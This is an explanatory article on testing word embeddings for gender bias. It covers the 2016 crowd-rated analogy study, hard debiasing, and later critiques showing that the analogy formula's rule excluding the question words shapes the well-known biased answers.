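# Crowd-rated word analogies as a test of gender bias in word embeddings

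## Word vectors, analogies and crowd ratings

A word embedding assigns each word in a vocabulary a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. A program learns these numbers by tracking which words appear near each other in a large body of text. Between about 2013 and 2020, embeddings were common in language software, from web search to programs that read CVs. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, tested whether one embedding reflected the gender stereotypes of the society that wrote its text. They used the embedding to generate word pairs of the form "she is to X as he is to Y" and paid people on an online platform to say which pairs were gender stereotypes. The share of pairs marked as stereotypes became a measure of bias. A fall in that share became evidence that "debiasing" worked, meaning that changing the vectors had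 stopped supposedly neutral words from leaning towards "she" or "he".

### From text to vectors

In the 1950s linguists noticed that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of an unfamiliar word, *ongchoi*. A reader who sees it near *garlic*, *rice* and salty sauces, which also appear near *spinach* and *chard*, will guess that ongchoi is a leafy green. To make the simplest kind of embedding, a program counts how often every other word appears within, for example, four words on either side of a given word. The row of counts is that word's vector. In a collection of Wikipedia text, *cherry* had *pie* nearby 442 times and *computer* twice, while *digital* had *pie* nearby 5 times and *computer* 1,670 times.

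To compare two vectors, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (length of u × length of v)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, which is treated as unrelated, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Dividing by the vectors' lengths matters because frequent words have large counts with many other words and would otherwise look similar to all of them. Using only the counts for pie, data and computer, Jurafsky and Martin get a cosine of 0.996 between digital and information, and 0.018 between cherry and information.

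Count vectors are as long as the vocabulary and consist mostly of zeros. The word2vec software, which grew out of *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013), learns much shorter ones. In one common version, every word starts with random numbers. As the program reads the text, it moves the vector for apricot a little towards the vector for jam wherever the two words stand near each other, and a little away from the vectors for a few randomly drawn words, such as Tolstoy. (It actually keeps two vectors per word, one for the word itself and one for the word as a neighbour.) After enough text, words that share neighbours have similar vectors, without anyone having labelled the text. The embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied came from Google News articles and gave 300 numbers to each of 3 million words and phrases.

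Word co-occurrence counts shape what word2vec learns, even though it never builds a table of them. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, a 2026 paper, draws on recent work that expresses the vectors in terms of the top eigenvectors, roughly the strongest patterns, of a normalized co-occurrence table. A gender pattern in the vectors should therefore come from a pattern in the text.

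A fixed word embedding gives each word one vector for all its uses. For example, "man" has the same vector whether it is an exclamation ("oh man!"), a verb ("man the station") or a noun meaning a male person. Later language models compute a new vector for a word in each context, but the studies of crowd-rated analogies are about the older, fixed vectors.

### Why a difference can stand for a relation

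Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that subtracting one word's vector from another's gives roughly the same result for many pairs of words with the same relation. For example, the vector for "apples" minus the vector for "apple" is close to "cars" minus "car", and "woman" minus "man" is close to "queen" minus "king".

Word-vector analogies are usually explained by ratios of co-occurrence rates. Suppose *her* appears four times as often near *woman* as near *man*, and also four times as often near *queen* as near *king*, and that the two ratios match for every other word in the vocabulary too. Successful embedding methods approximate the logarithms of co-occurrence rates, and logarithms turn equal ratios into equal differences, so the step from *man* to *woman* equals the step from *king* to *queen*. *On the Emergence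 of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why the ratios should match. Its model treats a word as a set of two-way attributes, such as feminine or masculine and royal or non-royal, each of which affects the neighbouring words independently of the rest. *King* and *queen* differ in one attribute, and *man* and *woman* differ in the same one, so the steps are exactly equal in the model. In Wikipedia text they are only approximately equal, and closer for some relations than for others. The regularity survives when researchers remove the pairs themselves (*king* with *queen*, *man* with *woman*) from the text, so it does not depend on sentences that mention both words.

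Two invented dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. The first measures how closely a word's contexts relate to royalty, and the second measures how feminine (positive) or masculine (negative) those contexts are.

| Word | Royal | Feminine (+) or masculine (−) | Cosine with (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | −2 | 0.00 |
| woman | 1 | 2 | 0.80 |
| king | 4 | −2 | 0.60 |
| queen | 4 | 1 | 0.98 |
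| crown | 5 | 0 | 0.89 |
| prince | 3 | −1 | 0.71 |

To answer "man is to king as woman is to ?", take king, subtract man and add woman:

(4, −2) − (1, −2) + (1, 2) = (4, 2)

No word has the exact vector (4, 2), so the method picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine with it. That word is queen, with a cosine of 0.98. Queen is not an exact match because the step from man to woman is (0, 4), while the step from king to queen is (0, 3). Published implementations usually scale every vector to length 1 first, but this example omits that step to keep the numbers whole.

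### The completion formula and its exclusion rule

Analogy completion means giving the embedding three words and asking for the fourth. Write the question as a : b :: c : ?, with man, king and woman as a, b and c. The standard method returns the word d that maximizes

cos(d, b − a + c)

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, named this 3CosAdd. They also showed that, for vectors of length 1, it always picks the same word as maximizing

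cos(d, b) − cos(d, a) + cos(d, c)

The second version is easier to understand. It looks for a word that is similar to king, similar to woman and dissimilar to man. The formula combines three ordinary similarity scores and has no term for the relation itself. Because the scores are added, a single large one can outweigh the others. For "London is to England as Baghdad is to ?", 3CosAdd returned Mosul, which is very similar to Baghdad, instead of Iraq. Levy and Goldberg's multiplicative variant, 3CosMul, rescales the cosines to run from 0 to 1 and maximizes cos(d, b) × cos(d, c) / (cos(d, a) + 0.001), which puts Iraq first.

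Both methods also use input-word exclusion, which means the answer may not be any of the words in the question. In the word2vec paper, Mikolov and colleagues note in a parenthesis that "we discard the input question words during this search". Levy and Goldberg define the vocabulary as excluding the question words, and Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, writes the exclusion into the formula as d ∉ {a, b, c}.

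In the invented example, queen is the nearest word even when the question words are allowed as answers, but in real embeddings the right answer usually isn't. When Linzen lifted the rule on a standard set of test questions, the nearest word was the third question word in 93% of cases and the second in 5%. For "debug is to debugging as scream is to ?", an unrestricted search will tend to return scream. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) attributes this to the steps between words, which vary too much from pair to pair to bring the sum closer to the intended answer than to the word it started from. Linzen grants that a person solving the puzzle would also rule out the question words. But building this rule into the search makes a correct answer weaker evidence that the relation exists in the vectors.

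### Questions with and without a correct answer

The test set of Mikolov and colleagues contains 19,544 questions, each with one right answer, such as Japan for "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to ?". Even a synonym counts as a mistake. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, call such analogies factual. "Man is to doctor as woman is to ?" has the same form but no answer key. Analogies like this are called open here.

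An open analogy doesn't state the relation between its words, so whoever solves it has to infer the relation first. The relation is fairly clear for Paris and France, but much less clear for man and doctor. If it is "a person of this sex who practises medicine", the answer for woman is doctor. If it is the grammatical relation that links actor to actress, the answer is again doctor, because English has no everyday feminine form of the word. But if it is "a job that people associate with this sex", nurse is a reasonable answer that accurately reflects a stereotype.

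Nissim and colleagues argue that anyone who reads bias into an embedding's answer should first be able to name the unbiased answer. For "man is to doctor as woman is to X", their own candidate is "doctor", but the formula cannot return it because input words are excluded. This exclusion later became a central objection to the best-known examples of bias. Among the remaining words, "physician" looks neutral and "nurse" looks stereotyped. "Gynecologist", a doctor whose patients are women, is harder to classify, and a person has to judge such cases because the formula cannot.

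### Meaning, association and stereotype

"Gendered" can describe what a word means, how writers use it, or what people believe about the thing it names.

The meanings of "queen" and "king" differ in gender, so the debiasing literature treats the words as a definitional pair. An embedding that lost this difference would be worse, and Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted their correction to leave such pairs alone.

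Bolukbasi and colleagues note that finding the vector for nurse close to the vector for woman proves little, since nurses are people and the vector is also fairly close to man. They look instead at whether the two distances are unequal. Such a difference reflects a statistical association in text, which need not follow the words' meanings. They cite a study of Wikipedia in which husband, a male word by definition, appeared significantly more often in articles about women than in articles about men. Researchers also cannot infer this kind of association from simple counts of phrases. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", presumably because writers leave the expected gender unstated, yet nurse lies closer to female than to male in the embedding. The vector reflects the whole range of words around nurse, and that phrase is a small part of it.

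Stereotypes are beliefs, which Bolukbasi and colleagues define as biases "widely held among a group of people". People associate nurses with women, and the word "nurse" has the same statistical association. The word "husband" also appears often with words about women in the articles used to train the embedding, but people don't believe that husbands are typically female. Establishing a stereotype therefore requires evidence about people's beliefs as well as an unequal distance between word vectors.

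Meaning is also harder to separate from stereotype in some words than in queen and king. Bolukbasi and colleagues classified 218 words from a vocabulary of 26,377 as gender-specific, a choice they call partly subjective. They mention beard, estrogen and rabbi as awkward cases. Careful people could also reasonably disagree about clothing words. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted vest as neutral because people of any gender may wear one, although the dictionary they used describes it as a man's undergarment. Yet in one of their questionnaires they give menswear as an example of a word associated with males by definition.

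### Asking a crowd

Crowdsourcing means splitting a job into small tasks and offering them online to many people, often for a small payment per task. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, the platform used in the 2016 study, a researcher posts questions and the payment for each, and workers choose which to answer. The researcher normally gives each question to several workers and averages their answers or takes a vote, which limits the effect of any one careless or eccentric answer.

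Crowd ratings appeal to researchers when no reference work has the answer, such as how similar muscle is to bone. Jurafsky and Martin describe SimLex-999, a dataset of word pairs that people rated for similarity from 0 to 10: "vanish" and "disappear" score 9.8, "muscle" and "bone" 3.65, and "hole" and "agreement" 0.3. Researchers then test an embedding against these ratings. Crowd ratings may suit stereotypes even better, because a belief is a stereotype only if many people hold it or at least recognize it.

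Bolukbasi and colleagues gave crowd workers two kinds of tasks. In the first, workers supplied words associated with each gender, in separate lists for those associated "definitionally" and "stereotypically". The examples for women were queen and Jane on the first list, and pink, sewing and nurse on the second. These lists can show whether an embedding lacks associations that people have. In the second kind of task, workers rated the embedding's output, which can show whether people recognize its associations. The researchers admitted only workers based in the United States because gender associations vary between cultures. They asked about stereotypes rather than the workers' own biases, partly because people may be more comfortable rating their culture's stereotypes than discussing their own prejudices.

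When an answer key is made from ratings rather than facts, a worker who disagrees with it is not necessarily wrong. A worker who denies that Tokyo is in Japan has made a mistake, but one who sees no stereotype in "she is to sewing as he is to carpentry" may have been inattentive, read the question differently, or come from a place where men sew.

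## The case for letting crowds judge generated analogies

Tolga Bolukbasi, Kai-Wei Chang, James Zou, Venkatesh Saligrama and Adam Kalai, researchers at Boston University and Microsoft Research, carried out the 2016 studies. They were concerned about software built on embeddings. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine someone searching for a doctoral student in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory had 127 nearly identical student pages. An embedding can improve this search because "phd student" and "graduate research assistant" have similar vectors. But the vectors for computing terms are also closer to male names than to female names. If two pages differed only in the names John and Mary, the search engine would rank John's page higher, making women harder to find in a field that already has few of them. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) give a similar example in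 *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, a short workshop paper from June of that year, and add that they do not know which large search engines, if any, use embeddings.

To find out how common such associations are, Bolukbasi and colleagues supplied only the words "she" and "he", and a program searched the vocabulary for pairs that differ in the same way. If they had instead written questions such as "man is to doctor as woman is to ?", their choice of questions would have settled much of the result, because a researcher can look for sexism by asking about doctors and programmers or avoid it by asking about kings. Kalai described the program's output on the blog of the Social Media Collective, a research group at Microsoft. It included brother and sister, guitarist and vocalist, and surgeon and nurse. It also included two pairs that few people would have thought to test,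 "sausages" with "buns" and "kidney stone" for he with "pregnancy" for she.

Generated analogies need to be sorted into those that reflect definitions and those that reflect stereotypes, and closeness to "she" or "he" is not enough to do this. Bolukbasi and colleagues took 100 words that crowd workers had called male or female by definition, and 100 that workers had called male or female by stereotype. They guessed each word's gender from whether its vector was closer to "she" or to "he", and were right for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones, so this measure does little to distinguish words like "queen" from words like "sewing". The researchers also trained a classifier that separated gender-specific words from neutral ones with a balanced accuracy of 95%, but it learned from a list that people had compiled by hand. People still have to decide which associations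 are definitional and which are stereotypes. The researchers left this to American crowd workers because, as they write in the workshop paper, "biases are cultural".

Bolukbasi and colleagues asked workers about stereotypes rather than personal bias partly for the workers' comfort, and partly because two people with different prejudices can still agree on what the common stereotype is. They also point to the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists infer a person's associations from how quickly they sort words. Its results often differ from what people report about themselves, which suggests that a survey of workers' own biases would have been a poor benchmark.

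### From two words to a list of pairs

Bolukbasi and colleagues began with the 50,000 most frequent entries in the Google News embedding. They kept only words and phrases with fewer than 20 characters and no capital letters, digits or punctuation marks, which left 26,377 entries. The pair Mary and John nevertheless appears in their published results. They scaled every vector to length 1.

The program then subtracts the vector for "he" from the vector for "she", which gives the she–he direction. For any two other words x and y, it subtracts y from x and checks how closely the result points the same way:

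S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if ‖x − y‖ ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise

Here ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two words, and δ is the distance threshold. A high score means that going from y to x is like going from "he" to "she". The 26,377 entries form almost 700 million ordered pairs.

The researchers set δ to 1. For vectors of length 1, distance and cosine similarity are linked by

‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 cos(x, y)

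so a distance of at most 1 means that 2 − 2 cos(x, y) ≤ 1, and therefore that the cosine is at least 0.5. The angle between the two words can be no more than 60 degrees. Two random directions in 300 dimensions are nearly at right angles, which puts them about 1.41 apart, so the threshold admits only words that are already fairly similar.

Without a threshold, the method would pick the y whose step from the starting word is most parallel to the step between "he" and "she". For the vast majority of starting words, that would be "her", because "her" is so much more feminine than almost anything else. The researchers also argue that people find it easier to compare similar things than very different ones. They write that the pairs become looser and more "creative" as the threshold, δ, increases, and say they chose 1 because it often works well in practice.

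Finally, the program ranks the pairs by score and keeps only the best pair for each x. If "sewing" scores well with both "carpentry" and "woodworking", only the better match stays on the list. The workshop version was stricter and didn't allow either word of a pair to appear again.

### Why not the usual analogy formula?

An obvious alternative was to look for pairs that complete a parallelogram with "she" and "he", by minimizing

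‖(she − he) − (x − y)‖

When x is fixed and only y is unknown, this method gives the same answer as 3CosAdd, the standard completion formula, and needs the same rule against returning an input word. Bolukbasi and colleagues rejected it because, once x is ruled out, the best y is often a near-synonym of x. In most of these cases, the method produces both "she is to x as he is to y" and "she is to y as he is to x", which can't both be good analogies.

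The parallelogram formula favors pairs of words that are close together, so it can rank near-synonyms above pairs that differ by gender. Suppose the difference between "she" and "he" has length 1, and two near-synonyms are 0.4 apart, with a difference at right angles to the she–he direction and so unrelated to gender. The squared distance between their difference and the she–he difference is 1 + 0.16 = 1.16. For two words that are 1 apart and whose difference has a cosine of 0.3 with the she–he direction, the squared distance is 1 + 1 − 0.6 = 1.40, so the formula ranks the near-synonyms higher. The cosine score ignores length and ranks the second pair higher, at 0.3 against 0 for the near-synonyms.

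To compare the two methods, the researchers took the first 100 pairs from each that contained no gender-specific word, and printed the first ten from each list that were missing from the other. The parallelogram method matched "petite" with "diminutive", and the new method matched it with "lanky". The parallelogram method's other pairs included "seventh" and "sixth", "east" and "west", and "unemployment rate" and "jobless rate". The new method's pairs included "volleyball" and "football", "nurse" and "surgeon", and "cupcakes" and "pizzas".

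This is good evidence that the new score finds more pairs connected with gender, as its designers intended. Because the program looks for the pairs most like she and he, the later percentages of pairs judged stereotyped describe the top of a list sorted by gender, not the embedding's vocabulary as a whole. No crowd rated the parallelogram list, so the comparison also relied on the researchers' own reading of twenty pairs. In the workshop paper, they say that they also tried a version of 3CosMul and that their own method worked best, but they don't explain how they judged this.

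The difference between the two methods mattered once critics attacked the completion formula, 3CosAdd. Chang replied on Twitter in May 2019 that the appendix had already discussed the problem with 3CosAdd and that this was "exactly the reason" for designing a different algorithm. The project page of Bolukbasi and colleagues reproduces the post.

### The first ratings: 1,000 pairs

For the workshop study, the researchers generated the 1,000 top-scoring pairs and showed each one to ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers answered yes or no to whether the pair made sense as an analogy and whether it showed a gender stereotype. The vocabulary included names and brands, so the list was more varied than the later list.

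According to the paper's text, 21% of the judgements were "stereotyped" and 32% were "nonsensical", but a caption gives 21% as the share of analogies. These are different quantities, because a pair with three stereotype votes adds to the share of judgements but might not count as a stereotyped analogy. If the text is right, the workers cast about 2,100 stereotype votes out of 10,000.

No worker saw a stereotype in 505 of the pairs. The 2,100 votes would therefore have fallen on the other 495, an average of just over four votes per pair, which is short of a majority of the ten. Fewer than thirty pairs received all ten votes, including surgeon and nurse, carpentry and sewing, pilots and flight attendant, and Hummer and minivan. Some of the pairs with no votes were definitional, such as gentlemen and ladies. Others were men's and women's names, such as Jon and Heidi, or were hard to make sense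 of, such as veterans and servicemen.

The pairs that all ten raters marked as stereotyped are the most persuasive part of the researchers' case. Nobody chose surgeon and nurse as a test item, yet every rater recognized the stereotype. But the generator also produced a good deal of noise: 32% of the judgements were "nonsensical", and no rater saw a stereotype in half of its best 1,000 pairs.

### The conference study: 150 pairs

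The longer paper, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2016, used the smaller vocabulary and only the top 150 pairs. Again ten workers judged each pair on the same two points. Bolukbasi and colleagues report that five or more workers found 72 of the pairs appropriate as gender analogies, and that five or more found 29 of them stereotyped, which is 19%. (The published votes give 29 only if the cut-off is six.)

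Since the two questions were separate, a pair could pass both. Hairdresser and barber, for example, got six votes as an appropriate analogy and five as a stereotype. At least 49 of the 150 pairs passed neither, including pink and red, which got three votes as a stereotype and none as an appropriate analogy.

The paper lists the votes but not the scores. Students at Carleton College later rebuilt the generator, and *Replicating ’Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemakers?’* (Ellis, Polanco and colleagues) gives scores for a few of the pairs. The table shows these scores beside the 2016 votes.

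| Pair (she – he) | Score | Rank in the rebuilt list | "Appropriate" votes | Stereotype votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| her – his | 0.68 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| businesswoman – businessman | 0.49 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| petite – lanky | 0.48 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| queens – kings | 0.37 | 47 | 10 | 1 |
| registered nurse – physician | 0.32 | 79 | 1 | 9 |
| sewing – carpentry | 0.30 | 100 | 2 | 9 |
| midwife – doctor | 0.26 | 154 | 1 | 10 |

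The pair petite and lanky, which most workers considered a stereotype, scores higher than queens and kings, which all ten considered appropriate. No cutoff score could have separated the stereotypes from the definitional pairs, which supports the decision to ask people.

The scores are also lower than the word "parallel" suggests. A cosine of 0.30 is an angle of about 73 degrees. That is still far from chance for any one pair, since two random directions in 300 dimensions rarely have a cosine above 0.15. But the program picks the highest-scoring pairs from a very large number, so some will score well by luck.

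The pair in the paper's title, computer programmer and homemaker, is missing from the published list of votes, so it illustrates the researchers' concern but is not part of the evidence behind the 19%. In the rebuilt list, homemaker's best partner was schoolteacher, with a score of 0.16 and a rank of 774.

### Hard debiasing and the fall to 6%

After measuring the stereotypes, the researchers tried to remove them. Their main method, hard debiasing, starts by finding a more reliable gender direction than "she" minus "he" alone. They took ten pairs, including woman and man, mother and father, and Mary and John, and calculated the difference within each. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the single direction that accounted for most of the variation in these differences. This direction, g, is a vector of length 1.

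The next step, neutralizing, removes this direction from every word that the researchers want to be gender-neutral:

w_new = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

The product w · g measures how far the word's vector w points along the gender direction g. The formula multiplies this product by g to get the part of the vector in that direction, subtracts that part, and scales the remainder to length 1. In an invented three-dimensional example, g is (1, 0, 0) and "nurse" is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). Subtracting the gender part leaves (0, 0.64, 0.48), which has length 0.8, so the new vector is (0, 0.8, 0.6). In the slides of a November 2016 talk, Bolukbasi and colleagues describe this as leaving the neutral words with 299 dimensions instead of 300.

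The last step, equalizing, deals with pairs such as grandmother and grandfather. It makes the two words' vectors identical except along g, where it places them at equal distances on either side of the midpoint. "Babysit" is then exactly as close to one as to the other. But equalizing also removes a real difference between the words, since English speakers can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" it. The researchers also offered a softer version, which balances removing gender against keeping the original distances between words. They found it less effective at reducing stereotyped pairs.

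Researchers still identify gender directions and subtract them. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) tests candidate gender directions in large language models by checking whether they preserve the gender information in first names. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) applies the same subtraction to grammatical gender.

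After hard debiasing, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 new pairs and had workers rate them in the same way. The share that most workers judged stereotypical fell from 19% to 6%, while the number of appropriate pairs stayed about the same. For "he is to doctor as she is to ?", the answer changed from nurse to physician. The embedding also did about as well as before on standard tests. Its score went from 62.3 to 62.4 on one word-similarity test and from 54.5 to 54.1 on another, and stayed at 57.0 on a set of analogy questions.

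The tests of similarity and analogy show that the method did little damage. The fall in stereotyped pairs is harder to interpret, because much of it follows from the formula. Neutralizing removes the component along g from every neutral word, and so from the difference between any two neutral words. Equalizing makes the difference between "she" and "he" lie entirely along g. The cosine between the two differences is therefore zero, so pairs such as nurse and surgeon or sewing and carpentry can no longer get a positive score, whatever a crowd might think of them. In the version rebuilt by Ellis and colleagues, the scores were not exactly zero, but the score for "registered nurse" dropped from 0.32 with "physician" to 0.03 with its new partner, "nursing".

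A pair can now reach the list only if at least one of its words was exempt from neutralizing. The published votes fit this, since all nine pairs that workers still judged stereotyped include a word from the researchers' list of gender-specific words, such as hostess (with bartender), ballerina (with dancer) and maid (with housekeeper). The second round of ratings therefore tested how the exempt words were paired, but could not test whether stereotypes about neutral words survived in another form. Later researchers used other methods to look for these.

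### Evidence from occupations

The researchers also had evidence that did not depend on generated pairs. They listed 327 occupations that are not gendered by definition and measured how far each one leaned towards "she" or "he". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist leaned furthest towards "she", and maestro, skipper and protege leaned furthest towards "he". Ten workers then rated each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral.

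Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the two sets of results using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between the embedding and the crowd was 0.51, which is moderate. The researchers also compared the Google News embedding with one that a different program, GloVe, had learned from web pages, and found a correlation of 0.81, so the leanings were probably not a quirk of word2vec or of news writing. However, the Google News embedding matched GloVe's considerably more closely than it matched the crowd. Some of what the two embeddings share may be a pattern in how people write about occupations that the crowd would not call a stereotype.

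One such pattern could be the proportion of women in each occupation. Nurses are mostly women, and an embedding could pick that up from accurate reporting. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, using the 2016 crowd ratings, which they obtained from Bolukbasi's team. (Zou worked on both projects.) They measured each occupation's gender leaning in the Google News embedding with several male and female words instead of only "he" and "she". The crowd's ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in these leanings, and the proportion of women accounted for 41%. In a statistical model that included both, the ratings still predicted the leanings, but the proportion of women added no significant predictive power.

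This is probably the best support for using crowd ratings as a standard, since it separates belief from employment statistics. The agreement is also closer than the original study's 0.51, although Garg and colleagues used a different measure and only occupations for which they had census figures. They caution that Mechanical Turk workers may not represent the US population.

The link is weaker outside occupations. In the journal version of their study, Garg and colleagues (2018) compared embeddings with surveys from 1977 and 1990 in which people had scored 230 adjectives for their association with men or women. Embeddings of text from those decades agreed with the surveys more than expected by chance, but in the weaker of the two comparisons the embedding accounted for only about 10% of the variation in the survey scores. Most of the generated pairs that workers judged stereotyped in 2016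 were not pairs of occupations, so the good results for occupations may make the method look better than it is.

Kalai later worked on a study that still asked about society's stereotypes but dropped the yes-or-no question. In *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) had a program find words associated with groups of first names. They then showed workers the words and the groups separately and asked which group people would stereotypically connect with each set of words. They thought that asking workers whether a given association is a stereotype might lead the workers to find a reason to say yes. A person could justify connecting the color red, for example, with almost any group. Workers had about eight groups to choose from on average, so guessing would match the program's answer about one time in eight. The most popular choice matched it 65%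 of the time. Only the 37% of workers who could reliably sort the names into groups took part, and they earned a bonus for agreeing with the majority, but they still recovered most of the associations without seeing the program's answers first.

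## The objection that the search rules force a biased answer

The most widely repeated examples of bias in word embeddings are single completions, in which a person supplies three words and the program finds the fourth, such as "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" and "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse." In a paper first posted in 2019, Nissim and colleagues object that these answers depend too much on input-word exclusion, the rule that the program may not return any word in the question.

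If an embedding has no gender association with medicine, the natural answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to ?" is "doctor". But the program excludes "doctor" from the candidates, so it has to return another word whether the embedding is free of stereotypes or full of them. The absence of "doctor" is therefore not evidence of bias. Nissim and colleagues conclude that nobody should ask the question under these conditions, and that if somebody does, "the model should not be charged with bias for not returning doctor".

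A defender of the rule could reply that an analogy needs four different words. The computer scientist Peter Turney's formal definition of analogy implies that the second and fourth words differ, and every question in the standard test set follows this pattern. But some sensible analogies repeat a word. The past tense of "split" is "split", the capital of Singapore is Singapore, and "cat is to animal as dog is to animal" is true. Another example, from *Abelian Neural Networks* (Abe, Maehara and Sato, 2021), is "apple is to apples as deer is to deer". A program that follows the rule cannot get any of these right.

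Bolukbasi and colleagues disclose the rule in an appendix, where they write that the standard definition "explicitly excludes the possibility of returning x itself". But their introduction presents "homemaker" as the embedding's answer without mentioning that the rule excluded "computer programmer". Nissim and colleagues believed that few people in the field knew about the rule, and report that the response to their first version confirmed this. The appendix shows that Bolukbasi and colleagues did not conceal the rule, but disclosing it does not change what a reader can infer from the answer.

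### Reruns with the input words allowed

The word2vec software, the gensim library and the code of Bolukbasi and colleagues all exclude input words from the results by default. Nissim and colleagues changed all three to allow input words, then ran three well-known analogy queries on the Google News embedding. They used 3CosAdd (the standard completion formula), 3CosMul (its multiplicative variant) and the 2016 pair score, which they adapted to find the best partner for a given word. The two completion formulas gave identical answers.

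| Question | 3CosAdd and 3CosMul, input words excluded | 3CosAdd and 3CosMul, input words allowed | Pair score, 2016 limits | Pair score, limits lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to ? | gynecologist | doctor | midwife | gynecologist |
| he is to doctor as she is to ? | nurse | doctor | nurse | nurse |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to ? | homemaker | computer programmer | (none) | schoolteacher |

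Without the rule, both completion formulas always return the occupation in the question. The first row also shows that the popular version of the doctor example is slightly wrong, because even with the rule, "man" and "woman" give "gynecologist". "He" and "she" give "nurse", as do "father" and "mother", according to Bolukbasi and colleagues.

The changes in the last column come instead from a larger vocabulary. For the pair score, Nissim and colleagues lifted the vocabulary limit along with the rule about input words. "Gynecologist" is the 51,839th most frequent entry in the embedding and "computer programmer" is the 57,255th, so the cutoff of 50,000 had excluded both. With the full vocabulary, "gynecologist" replaced "midwife", and the question about programmers got an answer for the first time.

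This also explains why the pair in the title of the 2016 paper is missing from the list that crowd workers rated. "Computer programmer" was not in the vocabulary, so the generator could not have produced the pair. Nissim and colleagues trace the pair to 3CosAdd. Kalai's post on the Social Media Collective blog, *amplifying and neutralizing gender bias using machine learning algorithms* (2016), instead lists computer programmer and homemaker among the pairs the generator found. He may have been describing an earlier run with a larger vocabulary or mixing the generator's results with those from 3CosAdd.

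The title example also depends on the exact wording of the query. In an earlier version of their paper, Nissim and colleagues replaced "computer programmer" with near-synonyms. "Homemaker" dropped to 165th place for "programmer", 13,374th for "coder" and 26,117th for "developer" (which can also mean someone who builds houses). If the embedding firmly associated men with programming and women with housework, "programmer" should have shown this about as well as "computer programmer" did.

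### What the change does to ordinary analogies

Allowing the input words is not clearly a fairer test. Nissim and colleagues describe the new answers as "arguably less biased", but the change also lowers accuracy on questions with known answers. They measured this on the standard test set of Mikolov and colleagues, averaging accuracy over its categories. The accuracy of 3CosAdd fell from 0.71 to 0.21, and that of 3CosMul from 0.73 to 0.45. In most of the new errors the program repeated the second word, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". In others it repeated the third, as in "short is to shorter as new is to new".

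Abe and colleagues found almost the same drop for 3CosAdd on this test, from 73.59% to 20.64%. On a harder set of 3,314 questions, accuracy fell from 26.07% to 5.34%. They also trained a neural network on similar questions to replace the addition and subtraction with a more flexible operation. It reached 20.82% with the input words allowed, much better than 3CosAdd but still wrong about four times in five.

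A word's cosine with itself is 1, the highest possible value. 3CosMul probably loses less because this value counts for less in a product than in a sum. 3CosMul still returned "doctor" and "computer programmer" in the reruns.

These results support Nissim and colleagues' claim that the exclusion rule shapes the answers. They also mean that, without that rule, the formula tends to return "doctor" whatever the embedding contains. Linzen's test had already shown that an unrestricted search nearly always returns the word it starts from, which is "doctor" here. The answer "woman is to doctor" is therefore no better evidence that the embedding is unbiased than "man is to king as woman is to king" would be.

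A short calculation shows how strong a stereotype would have to be to overcome this tendency. *Analogies minus analogy test* works out when another word can beat the starting word. Write s for the step from "he" to "she", and X for a rival to "doctor". With vectors of length 1, X wins against "doctor" only if

s · (X − doctor) > 1 − cos(X, doctor)

The left side measures how far the step from "doctor" to X goes in the direction of s, and the right side grows as X becomes less similar to "doctor". If D is the distance between X and "doctor", the right side equals D²/2, and the condition becomes

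cos(s, X − doctor) > D / (2 × length of s)

*Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson, 2020) reports a cosine of 0.61 between "she" and "he" in the Google News embedding, so s has a length of about 0.88. A further experiment by Nissim and colleagues implies that the distance between "doctor" and "nurse" is between 0.8 and 0.9. For "nurse" to win, the step from "doctor" to "nurse" would therefore need a cosine of about 0.45 to 0.51 with the step from "he" to "she".

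That is a very high bar. In the list of generated pairs that Ellis and colleagues rebuilt, "businesswoman" and "businessman" came fourth, with a score of 0.49. To meet it, "nurse" would have to be related to "doctor" about as purely by gender as "businesswoman" is to "businessman". A stereotype could be strong and offensive without coming close to that level.

The same reasoning applies to the analogies that made embeddings famous. If the exclusion rule disqualifies "nurse" as evidence of a stereotype, it also disqualifies "queen" as evidence that the embedding has learned about royalty and gender. The embedding may still have learned such relations, and *Analogies minus analogy test* proposes a way to check that doesn't depend on finding the nearest word. It compares the steps within correct pairs, such as France to Paris and China to Beijing, with the steps within shuffled pairs, such as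 France to Beijing. If the embedding represents the relation consistently, the correct steps should be more nearly parallel to one another than the shuffled ones. Several popular embeddings passed, but the paper concludes that researchers should stop using the usual analogy test.

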